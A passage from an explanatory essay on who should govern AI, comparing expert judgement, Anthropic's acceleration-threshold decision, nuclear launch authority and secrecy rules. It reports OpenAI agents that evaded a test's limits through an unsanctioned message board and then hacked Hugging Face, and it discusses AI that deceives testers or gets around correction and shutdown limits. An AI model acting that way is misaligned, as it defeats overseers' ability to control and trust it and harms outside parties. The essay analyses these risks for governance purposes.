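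Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion they agreed 49% of the time, and agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that experienced researchers match the expert label 77% of the time.

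The 77% describes only cases that the study selected for being clear. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's. In 17% of cases, the disagreement came from a researcher misreading the proposal. More careful reading would not remove the 23% that came from different assumptions about facts, such as how future AI systems will behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently.

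The results are weaker evidence about expertise in general, because ten fairly junior researchers may not represent the field, and they sometimes judged work outside their specialities. They were also rushed. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, since two experts can share a mistake and a dissenter may be right. The study is good evidence that a safety agency's advice would depend on whom it hired, but it does not show that a lay panel would choose better proposals.

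### Anthropic's threshold decision

In November 2026, experts at Anthropic had to make this kind of uncertain judgement about a matter that affects everyone. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if the company builds a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees the pace of its progress double or expects it to. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

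On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the filing concerned where the research is heading.

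Acting on a forecast was reasonable because by the time a test shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic had admitted on November 2 that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and waiting for proof could have meant repeating that mistake.

But informed people disagreed about the same situation. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By early November, Cotra thought that Anthropic had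 crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes researchers at both organisations as significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic chose both the threshold of 2 and what happens when it is reached, and those choices matter a great deal when the estimate is 1.97. No finding in computer science shows that a doubling is the right point to start worrying, and a more cautious company could have picked 1.5. The choices also affect governments and other developers, because faster AI development leaves them less time to prepare. The policy commits Anthropic to more monitoring and security research. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot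 commit to following them unilaterally".

Outsiders had little information to check the judgement against. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The people who could overrule management are also experts, and none of them has to stand for public election. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, another version of the filing, describes a trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who elect a majority of the board.

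### The case for experts

None of this makes lay judgement any better, and on several points the evidence clearly favours experts. Experts learn faster than the public. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the forecasting panel asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and only 0.07 for the public. The median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did about as well as a forecaster at the 3rd percentile of the main group.

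Experts also find errors that most readers would miss. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that the risks from automated research were low, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and how coarse the questions were. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. A legislator reading the original would probably have found the survey reassuring.

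Experts can also see evidence that the public cannot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text those models write as they reason.

This is a strong case for using experts and paying them to check one another, but a weaker one for letting one group decide alone. The Anthropic staff who wrote the faulty argument were experts too, and it took a separate organisation to find the fault. METR had access because the companies gave permission, and a legislature could require them to give its own advisers the same access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. It proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people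 oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### When nobody can evaluate the system

The case for experts depends on their ability to evaluate the systems they oversee. In two papers published in April 2026, Tony Rost examines what happens when they can no longer do so. The more theoretical one, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost sets out six conditions for legitimate authority, shows how each works in an existing institution, and then imagines giving a limited governing role to an AI far more capable than any human.

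| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Effect of a very large gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions that bind them | A sentencing algorithm with a secret method | Publishing the method would not help, because nobody could follow it |
| Accountability | Those in authority reveal what they do, justify it and face consequences | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge the justification or be sure of enforcing the consequences |
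| Corrigibility | People can correct the authority or shut it down | Roman dictators, limited to six months | The AI may be able to get around the limits |
| Non-domination | Nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives | The European Commission | The AI has that power even if it never abuses it |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | The AI does everything better, so its remit keeps growing |
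| Resilience | Failures stay contained | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

Rost's most original point is that these safeguards would fail together. Overseers need some ability to evaluate an authority independently in order to follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so if they lose that ability, they can do none of these. The safeguards on a central bank can fail separately, since it can be hard to understand and still have to answer to a legislature, which can replace its leaders.

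Rost raises the objection that a superhuman AI was bound to fail a test built from democratic theory. He replies that the test is not rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so the checks fail by definition once the gap is radical. Whether and when AI will reach that point remains open.

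In a companion paper, Rost looks for early signs in six existing arrangements, from sentencing algorithms to AI companies' voluntary commitments. He rates each on the six conditions and finds legitimacy and non-domination the most consistently strained. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement and that the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions, so either capability or weak institutions could explain the pattern. Two of his cases favour the second explanation. The sentencing algorithm predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers, yet he rates its legitimacy and accountability as strained. The US Food and Drug Administration oversees more sophisticated AI in medical devices, and he rates its accountability as strong because it reviews evidence before approval and can recall products. So far, good institutions seem to matter at least as much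 as the gap.

If AI does become too advanced for its overseers to evaluate, voters will lose the ability to evaluate it before experts do. Superior knowledge could support the experts' claim to rule only while they understood AI and most citizens could not. But the experts would still be human, so the gap between them and the public would be like the gap in other specialized fields. Citizens could compare the experts' predictions with events, listen to rival experts, and remove experts from their posts, as they can with central bankers. They could therefore delegate decisions to experts without accepting them as rulers.

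Once AI surpassed the experts too, they would lose the advantage that justified giving them power. Like everyone else, they could only trust the system or refuse to use it. Rost observes that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardians could have. Even then, Estlund's question of why knowing more should give anyone the right to rule would still apply to it.

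Nobody knows how long the intermediate period would last. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, while the median expert on the forecasting panel does not expect even general human-level AI until 2050. Experts already show signs of struggling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, says that models have become too capable for the company's best task-based tests of automated research. It also says that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous material.

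A defender of expert rule could reply that experts would not lose all their usefulness at once. They can cut a system off from the internet or shut it down without following its reasoning, and Rost finds that such outside controls hold up better than checks that depend on following it. But simpler controls are also easier for an inspector to explain to a legislature, so this reply also supports giving the public a role. The decision whether to build a system that nobody can evaluate comes before the system exists. Experts would have to admit that they could not check it, but citizens could understand that warning and decide whether to take the risk.

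## Speed and the power to give the order

Citizens can spend months considering whether anyone should build a dangerous AI system, but a president under nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to strike back. Van Buuren notes that the executive controls this decision in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, and usually one person gives the order. If the need for speed forces democracies into this arrangement, fast-moving AI might force them into a similar one.

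### Who can order a launch

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no one else's consent. A primer by the Congressional Research Service describes the procedure. When warning systems detect a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence and senior commanders, who assess the attack and explain the options. He can choose a prepared war plan from a briefcase known as the "Football", and he proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have to obey only legal orders, but doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

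Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that time. Some analysts estimate that detection and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Wellerstein (2019) compares who can order a nuclear strike in other countries, though secrecy leaves some details uncertain. In Britain the prime minister decides, and officers who receive the order have no discretion. The French president appears to need the agreement of a senior military adviser, who holds half of the launch codes. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When one person holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister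 takes the second role. In India the prime minister holds the authority, as head of a political council. China reportedly requires orders from the heads of two committees, but when Wellerstein wrote, one man headed both, so the second order added no check.

American presidents first got control over the use of nuclear weapons mainly to restrain the military, which civilian leaders thought would be too ready to use the bomb. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reports that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to drop the first atomic bombs, and that President Truman did not initiate it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military to drop no more without his explicit authority. The National Security Council made presidential control a written policy in 1948. No other country had nuclear weapons then, so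 the reason could not have been a need to answer a nuclear attack within minutes. In 1962 President Kennedy said there was no logical reason for the decision to be his, but that "history had given him this power."

### The always/never problem

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty of nuclear command the always/never problem. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Codes, locks and rules that require two people to act together help prevent accidental or unauthorised use, but each could also block a proper order. Allowing deputies to act if the leader dies makes it more likely that a proper order can be given, though every deputy is one more person who could start a war by mistake. President Eisenhower accepted that risk when he authorised certain commanders to launch if he was unavailable, according to Harvard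 Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*.

The American system is strict about "never" for everyone except the president. Wellerstein points out that a two-person rule is standard in every other nuclear setting. The system is also weak on "always", because it relies so heavily on one person and one card. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw his codes away with his clothes, and the FBI later found them in the rubbish.

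### When a launch decision is urgent

Van Buuren examines whether democracies need to concentrate command in this way. She observes that only retaliation is urgent, since a country considering a first strike doesn't have to act before incoming missiles land. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A country facing imminent defeat might have less time, but still far more than a few minutes. A small group of discreet legislators or judges could therefore take part in the decision. If the target had no nuclear weapons, an even wider debate would be possible, though it would warn the enemy.

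Retaliation makes sense only under some strategies, because it cannot stop missiles already in flight. A large country might survive the first attack and destroy enemy weapons before they could be used in a second, but a small country might have nothing left to save. According to a 1954 estimate, ten thermonuclear warheads of ten megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. The threat of retaliation may still deter an attack, but that depends on what the enemy believes. If the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter the enemy, a government does not need to guarantee that it will retaliate.

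Even a government that insists on guaranteed retaliation may be able to wait before ordering it. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, so they should survive a first strike and could fire days or even months later. India has adopted delayed retaliation, which in principle gives it time to reassemble its leadership before anyone decides how to respond.

An attack might kill the leaders while the submarines survive. An unelected officer or a secretly chosen deputy would then have to decide. Anyone who wants an elected official to make the decision has a reason to want it made before the bombs land. Van Buuren calls this a paradox because wanting a democratic decision makes the decision urgent, and the urgency excludes almost everyone from making it.

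She concludes that concentrated command is a strategic limit. A government could let more people decide and accept delayed or less certain retaliation, or it could keep retaliation fast but delegate it openly, to known officials under published instructions. But a devastated country might be invaded before it could form a new government, and nobody can test in advance how much uncertainty an enemy would tolerate. Her argument therefore does not prove that sole authority is a mistake. However, the case for sole authority rests on the danger of a sudden attack, so a president's sole power to strike first is much harder to defend.

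The speed and destructiveness of nuclear war inherently limit democratic control over it. A government can fight a nuclear war without the cooperation of the many people it needs in a conventional war, who can dodge the draft, refuse to work in arms factories or lose the will to fight.

### Monarchy and despotism

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, calls the same arrangement "thermonuclear monarchy" and thinks no reform of command can fix it. Harvard Magazine explains her idea of "out-of-ratio" weapons, which let a very small number of people kill a very large number. As she reads the US Constitution, war requires both a declaration by Congress and a population willing to fight. She attributes the South's defeat in the American Civil War partly to the 250,000 soldiers who deserted. Nuclear weapons bypass both requirements, so Scarry wants to eliminate them. In the meantime she would restore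 the draft, treat a president who goes to war without a declaration as impeachable, and perhaps have presidents report each year how often they had considered a nuclear strike.

Scarry is persuasive about the second brake, because no voting procedure can replace the power of ordinary people to refuse to fight. She is less convincing when she blames nuclear weapons for the decline of Congress. Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the bomb, but it had plenty of time to vote on the conventional wars it allowed presidents to fight. Wellerstein cites an analysis that found that Congress has often been willing to let presidents wage war, and that some members are more eager for war than the president.

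Daniel Deudney calls control over the use of nuclear weapons "nuclear despotism". *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* (Doyle, 2013) quotes him as saying that the term fits because decisions about nuclear use are made quickly, by one person, and with no one to represent the interests of the people affected at the time. But Deudney concedes that the leaders of nuclear-armed states still answer to voters, courts and legislatures in other matters. These countries have not become despotisms, even though one person controls the decision to use nuclear weapons.

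That is only partly reassuring about AI. Doyle explains that nuclear deterrence never required a government to mobilise the whole of society, as a long conventional war does. Most nuclear weapons sit unused, but people use AI for ordinary work every day, so an official with emergency powers over it could affect far more of their lives.

### One person or several

Wellerstein sets out four arguments for letting one person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The first is speed. Another is that extra steps might weaken deterrence, because an enemy could hope to prevent retaliation by killing someone whose consent was required. Some people also believe that such a grave decision needs a single mind, much as Plato thought a ship needed a single captain. The last argument is that civilians should control the weapons. It has historical support, because through the 1960s presidents several times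 resisted military advice to use them.

None of these arguments rules out a second civilian. Two elected officials would preserve civilian control as well as one does, and Wellerstein suggests that the power could revert to one person in defined emergencies, which would give an enemy less reason to kill the other. He also observes that Plato used the ship analogy to justify dictatorship in general, so the argument would justify more than a democrat could accept.

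Another defence, which the Congressional Research Service reports, is that a president who can launch quickly does not have to. He can wait for better information and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war.

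Choosing whether one person or several must approve an order is a form of the always/never problem. Suppose each official would wrongly approve 10% of reckless orders and wrongly refuse 10% of justified ones, and that they judge independently. If two must agree, only 1% of reckless orders go ahead, but 19% of justified ones are blocked. If three must agree, the figures are 0.1% and about 27%.

Officials who hear the same briefing and feel the same fear will not judge independently, so a real group would offer less protection against reckless orders than these numbers suggest. Wellerstein warns that small groups are prone to groupthink and that members of large ones may each leave the responsibility to the others. Still, the drawback of adding a second person may be tolerable, because an enemy that faced an 81% chance of nuclear retaliation instead of 90% would have little reason to feel safer.

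Wellerstein finds it more sensible to give a veto over the order to another civilian than to the military, because a formal military veto would weaken civilian control. Some people think the military already provides a check, because officers would refuse a plainly insane order. Wellerstein asks why, if so, the veto isn't made official. An informal veto might fail to stop a bad order that was not obviously insane, and it could also cause confusion when an order was justified.

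### Proposals for reform

Proposals differ mainly in how many people would have to agree to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed that a president should need authorisation from Congress to use them first. Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders. Under a plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, the two officials next in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the House speaker, would also have to consent, unless nobody could reach them in time. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the attorney general confirm that an order was legal. Bruce Blair's more radical proposal is to phase out the land-based missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground, so that no president would feel pressed to launch them before they were destroyed.

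Wellerstein doubts that the full Congress would ever approve a first strike, and he thinks just asking for approval could cause an international crisis. Rules that cover only first use would also let the president respond on any scale, without asking anyone, if terrorists set off a nuclear device or a small state fired one missile that failed in flight.

Bills before the current Congress mostly concern first use. The best known is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* explains that an earlier version addressed who decides, but did not set an overall policy on first use or directly change the technical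 means of launch. Another bill, H.R. 8902, would only require the secretary of defence to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when there is no declaration of war. None of these bills has become law, and any not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

It is also unclear how far Congress may limit the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's primer describes that authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Wellerstein argues that no statute specifies who may order nuclear use, and that the Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress. A text from Senator Markey's office (2025) states that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole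 authority.

The war with Iran has made the issue more pressing. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president showed many of the psychological traits that might lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. By October, more than 200 groups had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026).

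Congress had already tried to end the conventional war. In June the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order US troops out. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that the resolution did not have the force of law and that the war went on for months. Congress had time to deliberate and reached a decision, but it could not make the president obey. Neither a slower launch procedure nor more time to decide about AI would by itself solve that problem.

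### Which AI decisions are urgent

Nuclear retaliation is difficult for a democracy because it happens very fast and cannot be undone. Most decisions about AI do not have both of these features. The times in the table are rough and would vary by case.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone reverse it? | Would rules set in advance and reviewed afterwards be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Weeks or months | Usually, if the developer deletes the model before anyone copies or misuses it | For most runs. If the model might escape control during training, outsiders should approve the run first |
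| Releasing a model through the developer's own service | Weeks or months | The developer can end access but cannot undo harm already done | Usually, if the rules say which abilities require it to be withheld |
| Publishing model weights | As long as the developer chooses to wait | No | No. A later review cannot recall the copies, so a dangerous model needs separate approval beforehand |
| Withdrawing a model | Hours to weeks | Yes, though users lose the service in the meantime | Yes, if the review is prompt |
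| Stopping a system that is causing harm | Seconds to hours | Usually, unless people depend on it for something vital | Yes. Only rules set in advance would be fast enough |

The first three decisions leave time for a legislature to set rules and for a public body to apply them. When they seem urgent, it is usually because a company or government fears that a rival will get ahead while it waits, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to stop training. The fear may be justified, but it is an assumption about strategy, like the belief that a country must be able to retaliate at once. Under van Buuren's test, those who want to bypass the public should say what the rival could do with a lead of a few weeks and why that would be worse than an unchecked decision. General rules would also delay developers less than a new debate about each model.

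Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as launching a missile, but nothing forces the developer to hurry. Requiring several people to approve publication therefore does little harm, because the developer can still publish the weights a month later if the model turns out to be safe.

Stopping a harmful system is the decision that most resembles retaliation, because a few minutes may matter. But an official who stops an AI system after a false alarm can usually restart it, while one who launches missiles after a false alarm may kill millions of people. It therefore makes sense for a stop order to worry more about "always" than about "never". A law could let any one of three officials give the order instead of requiring all three to agree. With the same error rates as before, a dangerous system would keep running only 0.1% of the time, though the officials would needlessly stop about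 27% of the harmless systems that came before them.

Whether that is too many false alarms depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. If stopping a system does harm *C* and failing to stop a dangerous one does harm *H*, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, a probability just over 0.1% is enough. Experts can estimate the probability, but the size of *H* is partly a moral question, as in Dahl's choice between two nuclear strategies. A legislature can settle that question in advance, so that the official on duty only has to judge whether the probability of danger is above the threshold.

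The power to stop a system still needs limits. If hospitals or power stations depended on the system, a sudden stop could kill people, and *C* would be much higher. A government might also use the power to punish a company it disliked, or to switch off a service its opponents relied on. The law could therefore require the official who stops a system to give reasons within a day, and the order could lapse after a week unless a wider body renewed it. This review is useful because a stop can be reversed. For example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and they were back within three weeks.

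Greater speed strengthens the case for a single leader only up to a point. A committee can decide in a few days. In ten minutes, one person can decide but a committee probably cannot. In ten seconds, even a president is too slow, so someone has to choose the response beforehand. In a crisis at machine speed, the leader and the legislature would therefore both have to rely on standing rules, and there is usually time to write those in public.

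In one of two harder cases, nobody gives a single order that others could review. A company might use a model internally for a little more of its research each week and supervise it a little less, until the company could no longer easily do without it. Each step would be slow and reversible, but the company might not be able to reverse the whole process. A legislature could set points at which the company must stop and ask for permission to continue.

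The other is a decision that is both fast and irreversible, such as letting an AI system strike back during a war. AI would then raise the same problem as nuclear weapons, and a review afterwards might come too late. Congress has already set one rule in advance. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026. The policy keeps people involved in carrying out the order, but one person still decides whether to give it.

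## What must be kept secret

Congress could publish its rule about AI in nuclear command because the rule works just as well when enemies know it. Other policies stop working once they are public. Tax officials can't announce which returns they will audit, and police can't warn the people whose phones they are tapping. But voters who don't know what officials are doing can't judge whether it is right. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) treats this as a conflict within democracy, because citizens may want policies that work only in secret.

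Thompson argues that the decision to keep a secret must itself be public. A legislature can openly debate whether tax officials may secretly choose whom to audit, what they may consider and who later checks their choices, without naming any taxpayer. Following Thompson, Van Buuren says that officials must eventually publish what they hid, and that people must meanwhile be able to discuss what kinds of things are secret. Drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok and others, she adds that officials should state the secrecy's purpose and scope, and that someone must be able to hold them to account if they abuse it.

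*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* returns to Thompson's argument by noting that political authority does not depend on content. A law binds people because of who made it, whether or not they like what it requires. But citizens who can't find out that a policy exists can't check that it came from anyone entitled to make it, even if they needn't know what it contains for it to bind them.

Thompson's answer works poorly for secrets that officials give away by admitting they have them. For example, van Buuren points out that a government that admits it is lying about its willingness to use nuclear weapons weakens its threat about as much as one that admits it is unwilling to use them.

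### How nuclear secrecy grew

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government required it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. It is hard to find a better case for secrecy, since a few people withheld a specific result from a specific enemy and it may well have mattered.

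Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States treated information about making nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it was secret by default, whoever produced it. Van Buuren notes that this covered even information from unclassified sources, so nobody could know exactly what was secret. Congress had passed the law in public, as Thompson would want, but its unclear scope left the public little to debate.

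Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, on which van Buuren draws, describes how secrecy rules grew over several decades into a complex system that reached well beyond nuclear weapons. US officials denied accidents, distorted the record of them to seem infallible, and greatly understated what the arsenal cost. The British, French and Swedish governments hid costs and risks from voters, and even the decision to pursue a weapon. India first kept its programme secret to withstand American scrutiny, and now conceals even the costs of its nuclear energy.

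Van Buuren attributes excessive secrecy partly to the incentive to take too many precautions when nobody knows how many are enough. The executives who decide what to hide can also use secrecy to escape blame. US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, so a citizen who first voted at 18 would be about 75 before she could read what the government she chose had done.

It is unclear how much this secrecy improved safety. Mark and Scher note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no one else has been widely reported to have one, though they say secrecy may have worked indirectly. Van Buuren judges that "born secret" failed to control the spread of nuclear science. Both views could be right, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium and a large industrial plant. In any case, hiding accidents and budgets from voters did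 not help keep bomb designs from an enemy.

### Sorting AI secrets

To avoid repeating this history, a government would have to decide about each kind of information separately. The entries below are rough judgements, and the right period would vary from case to case.

| Information | What disclosure would cost | Who needs to know | How long to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone could run the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies | The few people who work directly with the weights | As long as the model is dangerous in the wrong hands |
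| Training methods | Rivals could build equally capable models sooner | Evaluators and officials who judge how fast AI is advancing | Months or a few years, until others find the same methods |
| Security flaws that a model has found | Attackers could exploit them | Whoever maintains the affected systems | Until the repair is in place |
| Test questions | Developers could train models to pass, so scores would mean little | The testers and those who check their work | Until the testers retire the test |
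| Test results | Usually little, unless they reveal a method or an open weakness | The public | Only until the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Safety incidents | Embarrassment and lawsuits, and sometimes a recipe for a copycat | Regulators at once, then the public | Days or weeks |
| Decision rules | Developers could aim to stay just below a threshold | The public | Not at all |

AI model weights should be protected more strictly than most nuclear information has been. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who steals weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

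Publishing decision rules creates a real risk that developers will aim to stay just below a threshold. Schools handle the same problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the exam secret. A regulator could likewise publish which abilities trigger a restriction and keep the test questions secret. At present, the US government does not publish even its framework for testing frontier models.

The nuclear precedent is most worrying for safety incidents, because the people who know about an accident are usually the people it embarrasses. In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British government to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they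 were adequate (House of Commons, 2026). METR investigated the incident and was able to publish a detailed report, which included its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra (2026), who helped write the report, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

### Guarding the weights

Keeping model weights from a hostile state is much harder than keeping them from ordinary criminals. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes RAND's scale of five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the world's best cyber-espionage groups, which can have more than 1,000 staff and work on one target for years. While their hackers attack the network, others recruit the target's employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or measure a building's power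 use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

The defences would begin with a guarded, thick-walled data centre whose computers have no connection to the outside world. Staff would leave phones and even fitness trackers at the door, and investigators would check the supply chain for back doors.

The staff are the hardest part to secure. A standard government background check can take months or years and cover a person's finances, friends and family, sometimes with a polygraph test. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so a project might be unable to clear many of the best candidates. Those who passed would be continually monitored for unusual behaviour. After Edward Snowden leaked its documents, the National Security Agency began treating every employee as a possible threat and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

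These measures also make dissent harder. Software that flags people copying sensitive files can't easily distinguish a spy from an employee gathering evidence for a regulator. A researcher whose job depends on a clearance has a strong reason not to annoy the people who can withdraw it. Dividing the work into compartments means fewer people understand the whole project well enough to object to it.

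In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan before publicly offering it terms of surrender. Truman did not see the petition before the attack, and the Army then stopped Szilard from publishing it. Secrecy rules could similarly keep AI employees' warnings from the public. Much of what the public knows about employees' fears at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from Mills's report, whose sources would have risked far more under wartime secrecy rules.

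But weights can be protected without putting a whole company under such rules. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work in an AI laboratory needs no direct access to the full weights, and that SL5 would restrict only small groups. A law could therefore apply the strictest controls to the weights rather than to everything employees know about the model. It could forbid an engineer from copying the weights and still protect her if she tells a legislator that the model deceives its testers.

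Security still conflicts with public use. Nevo knows of no reliable way to stop people from extracting a model's secrets once it is online. Outsiders can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, and researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Weights are therefore safest when no outsider can use the model, but this also leaves the public with less experience of what AI can do.

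### METR's redacted assessment

For METR's November assessment, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August 12 and October 29, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a figure of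 1.9. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The redactions matter a great deal because the range is so wide. A speed-up of 1.1 would be minor, but one of 2.9 would leave governments far less time to prepare. METR relied partly on redacted evidence to choose between such possibilities, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

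Part of Anthropic's reason is sound. Publishing a description of how it trains models faster could help a less careful competitor. But the company also withheld information that would not help a competitor. It acknowledged only in the private version of its August report that the speed-up could plausibly be above a factor of two, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. A legislator would want to know about that uncertainty.

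METR's terms did meet some of Thompson's and Bok's conditions. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The terms for an earlier, more limited review were worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but if it had blocked publication, readers might never have known that there was a review. The November arrangement still lacked an independent judge of the redactions, since Anthropic, whose secrets were at stake, decided what to remove.

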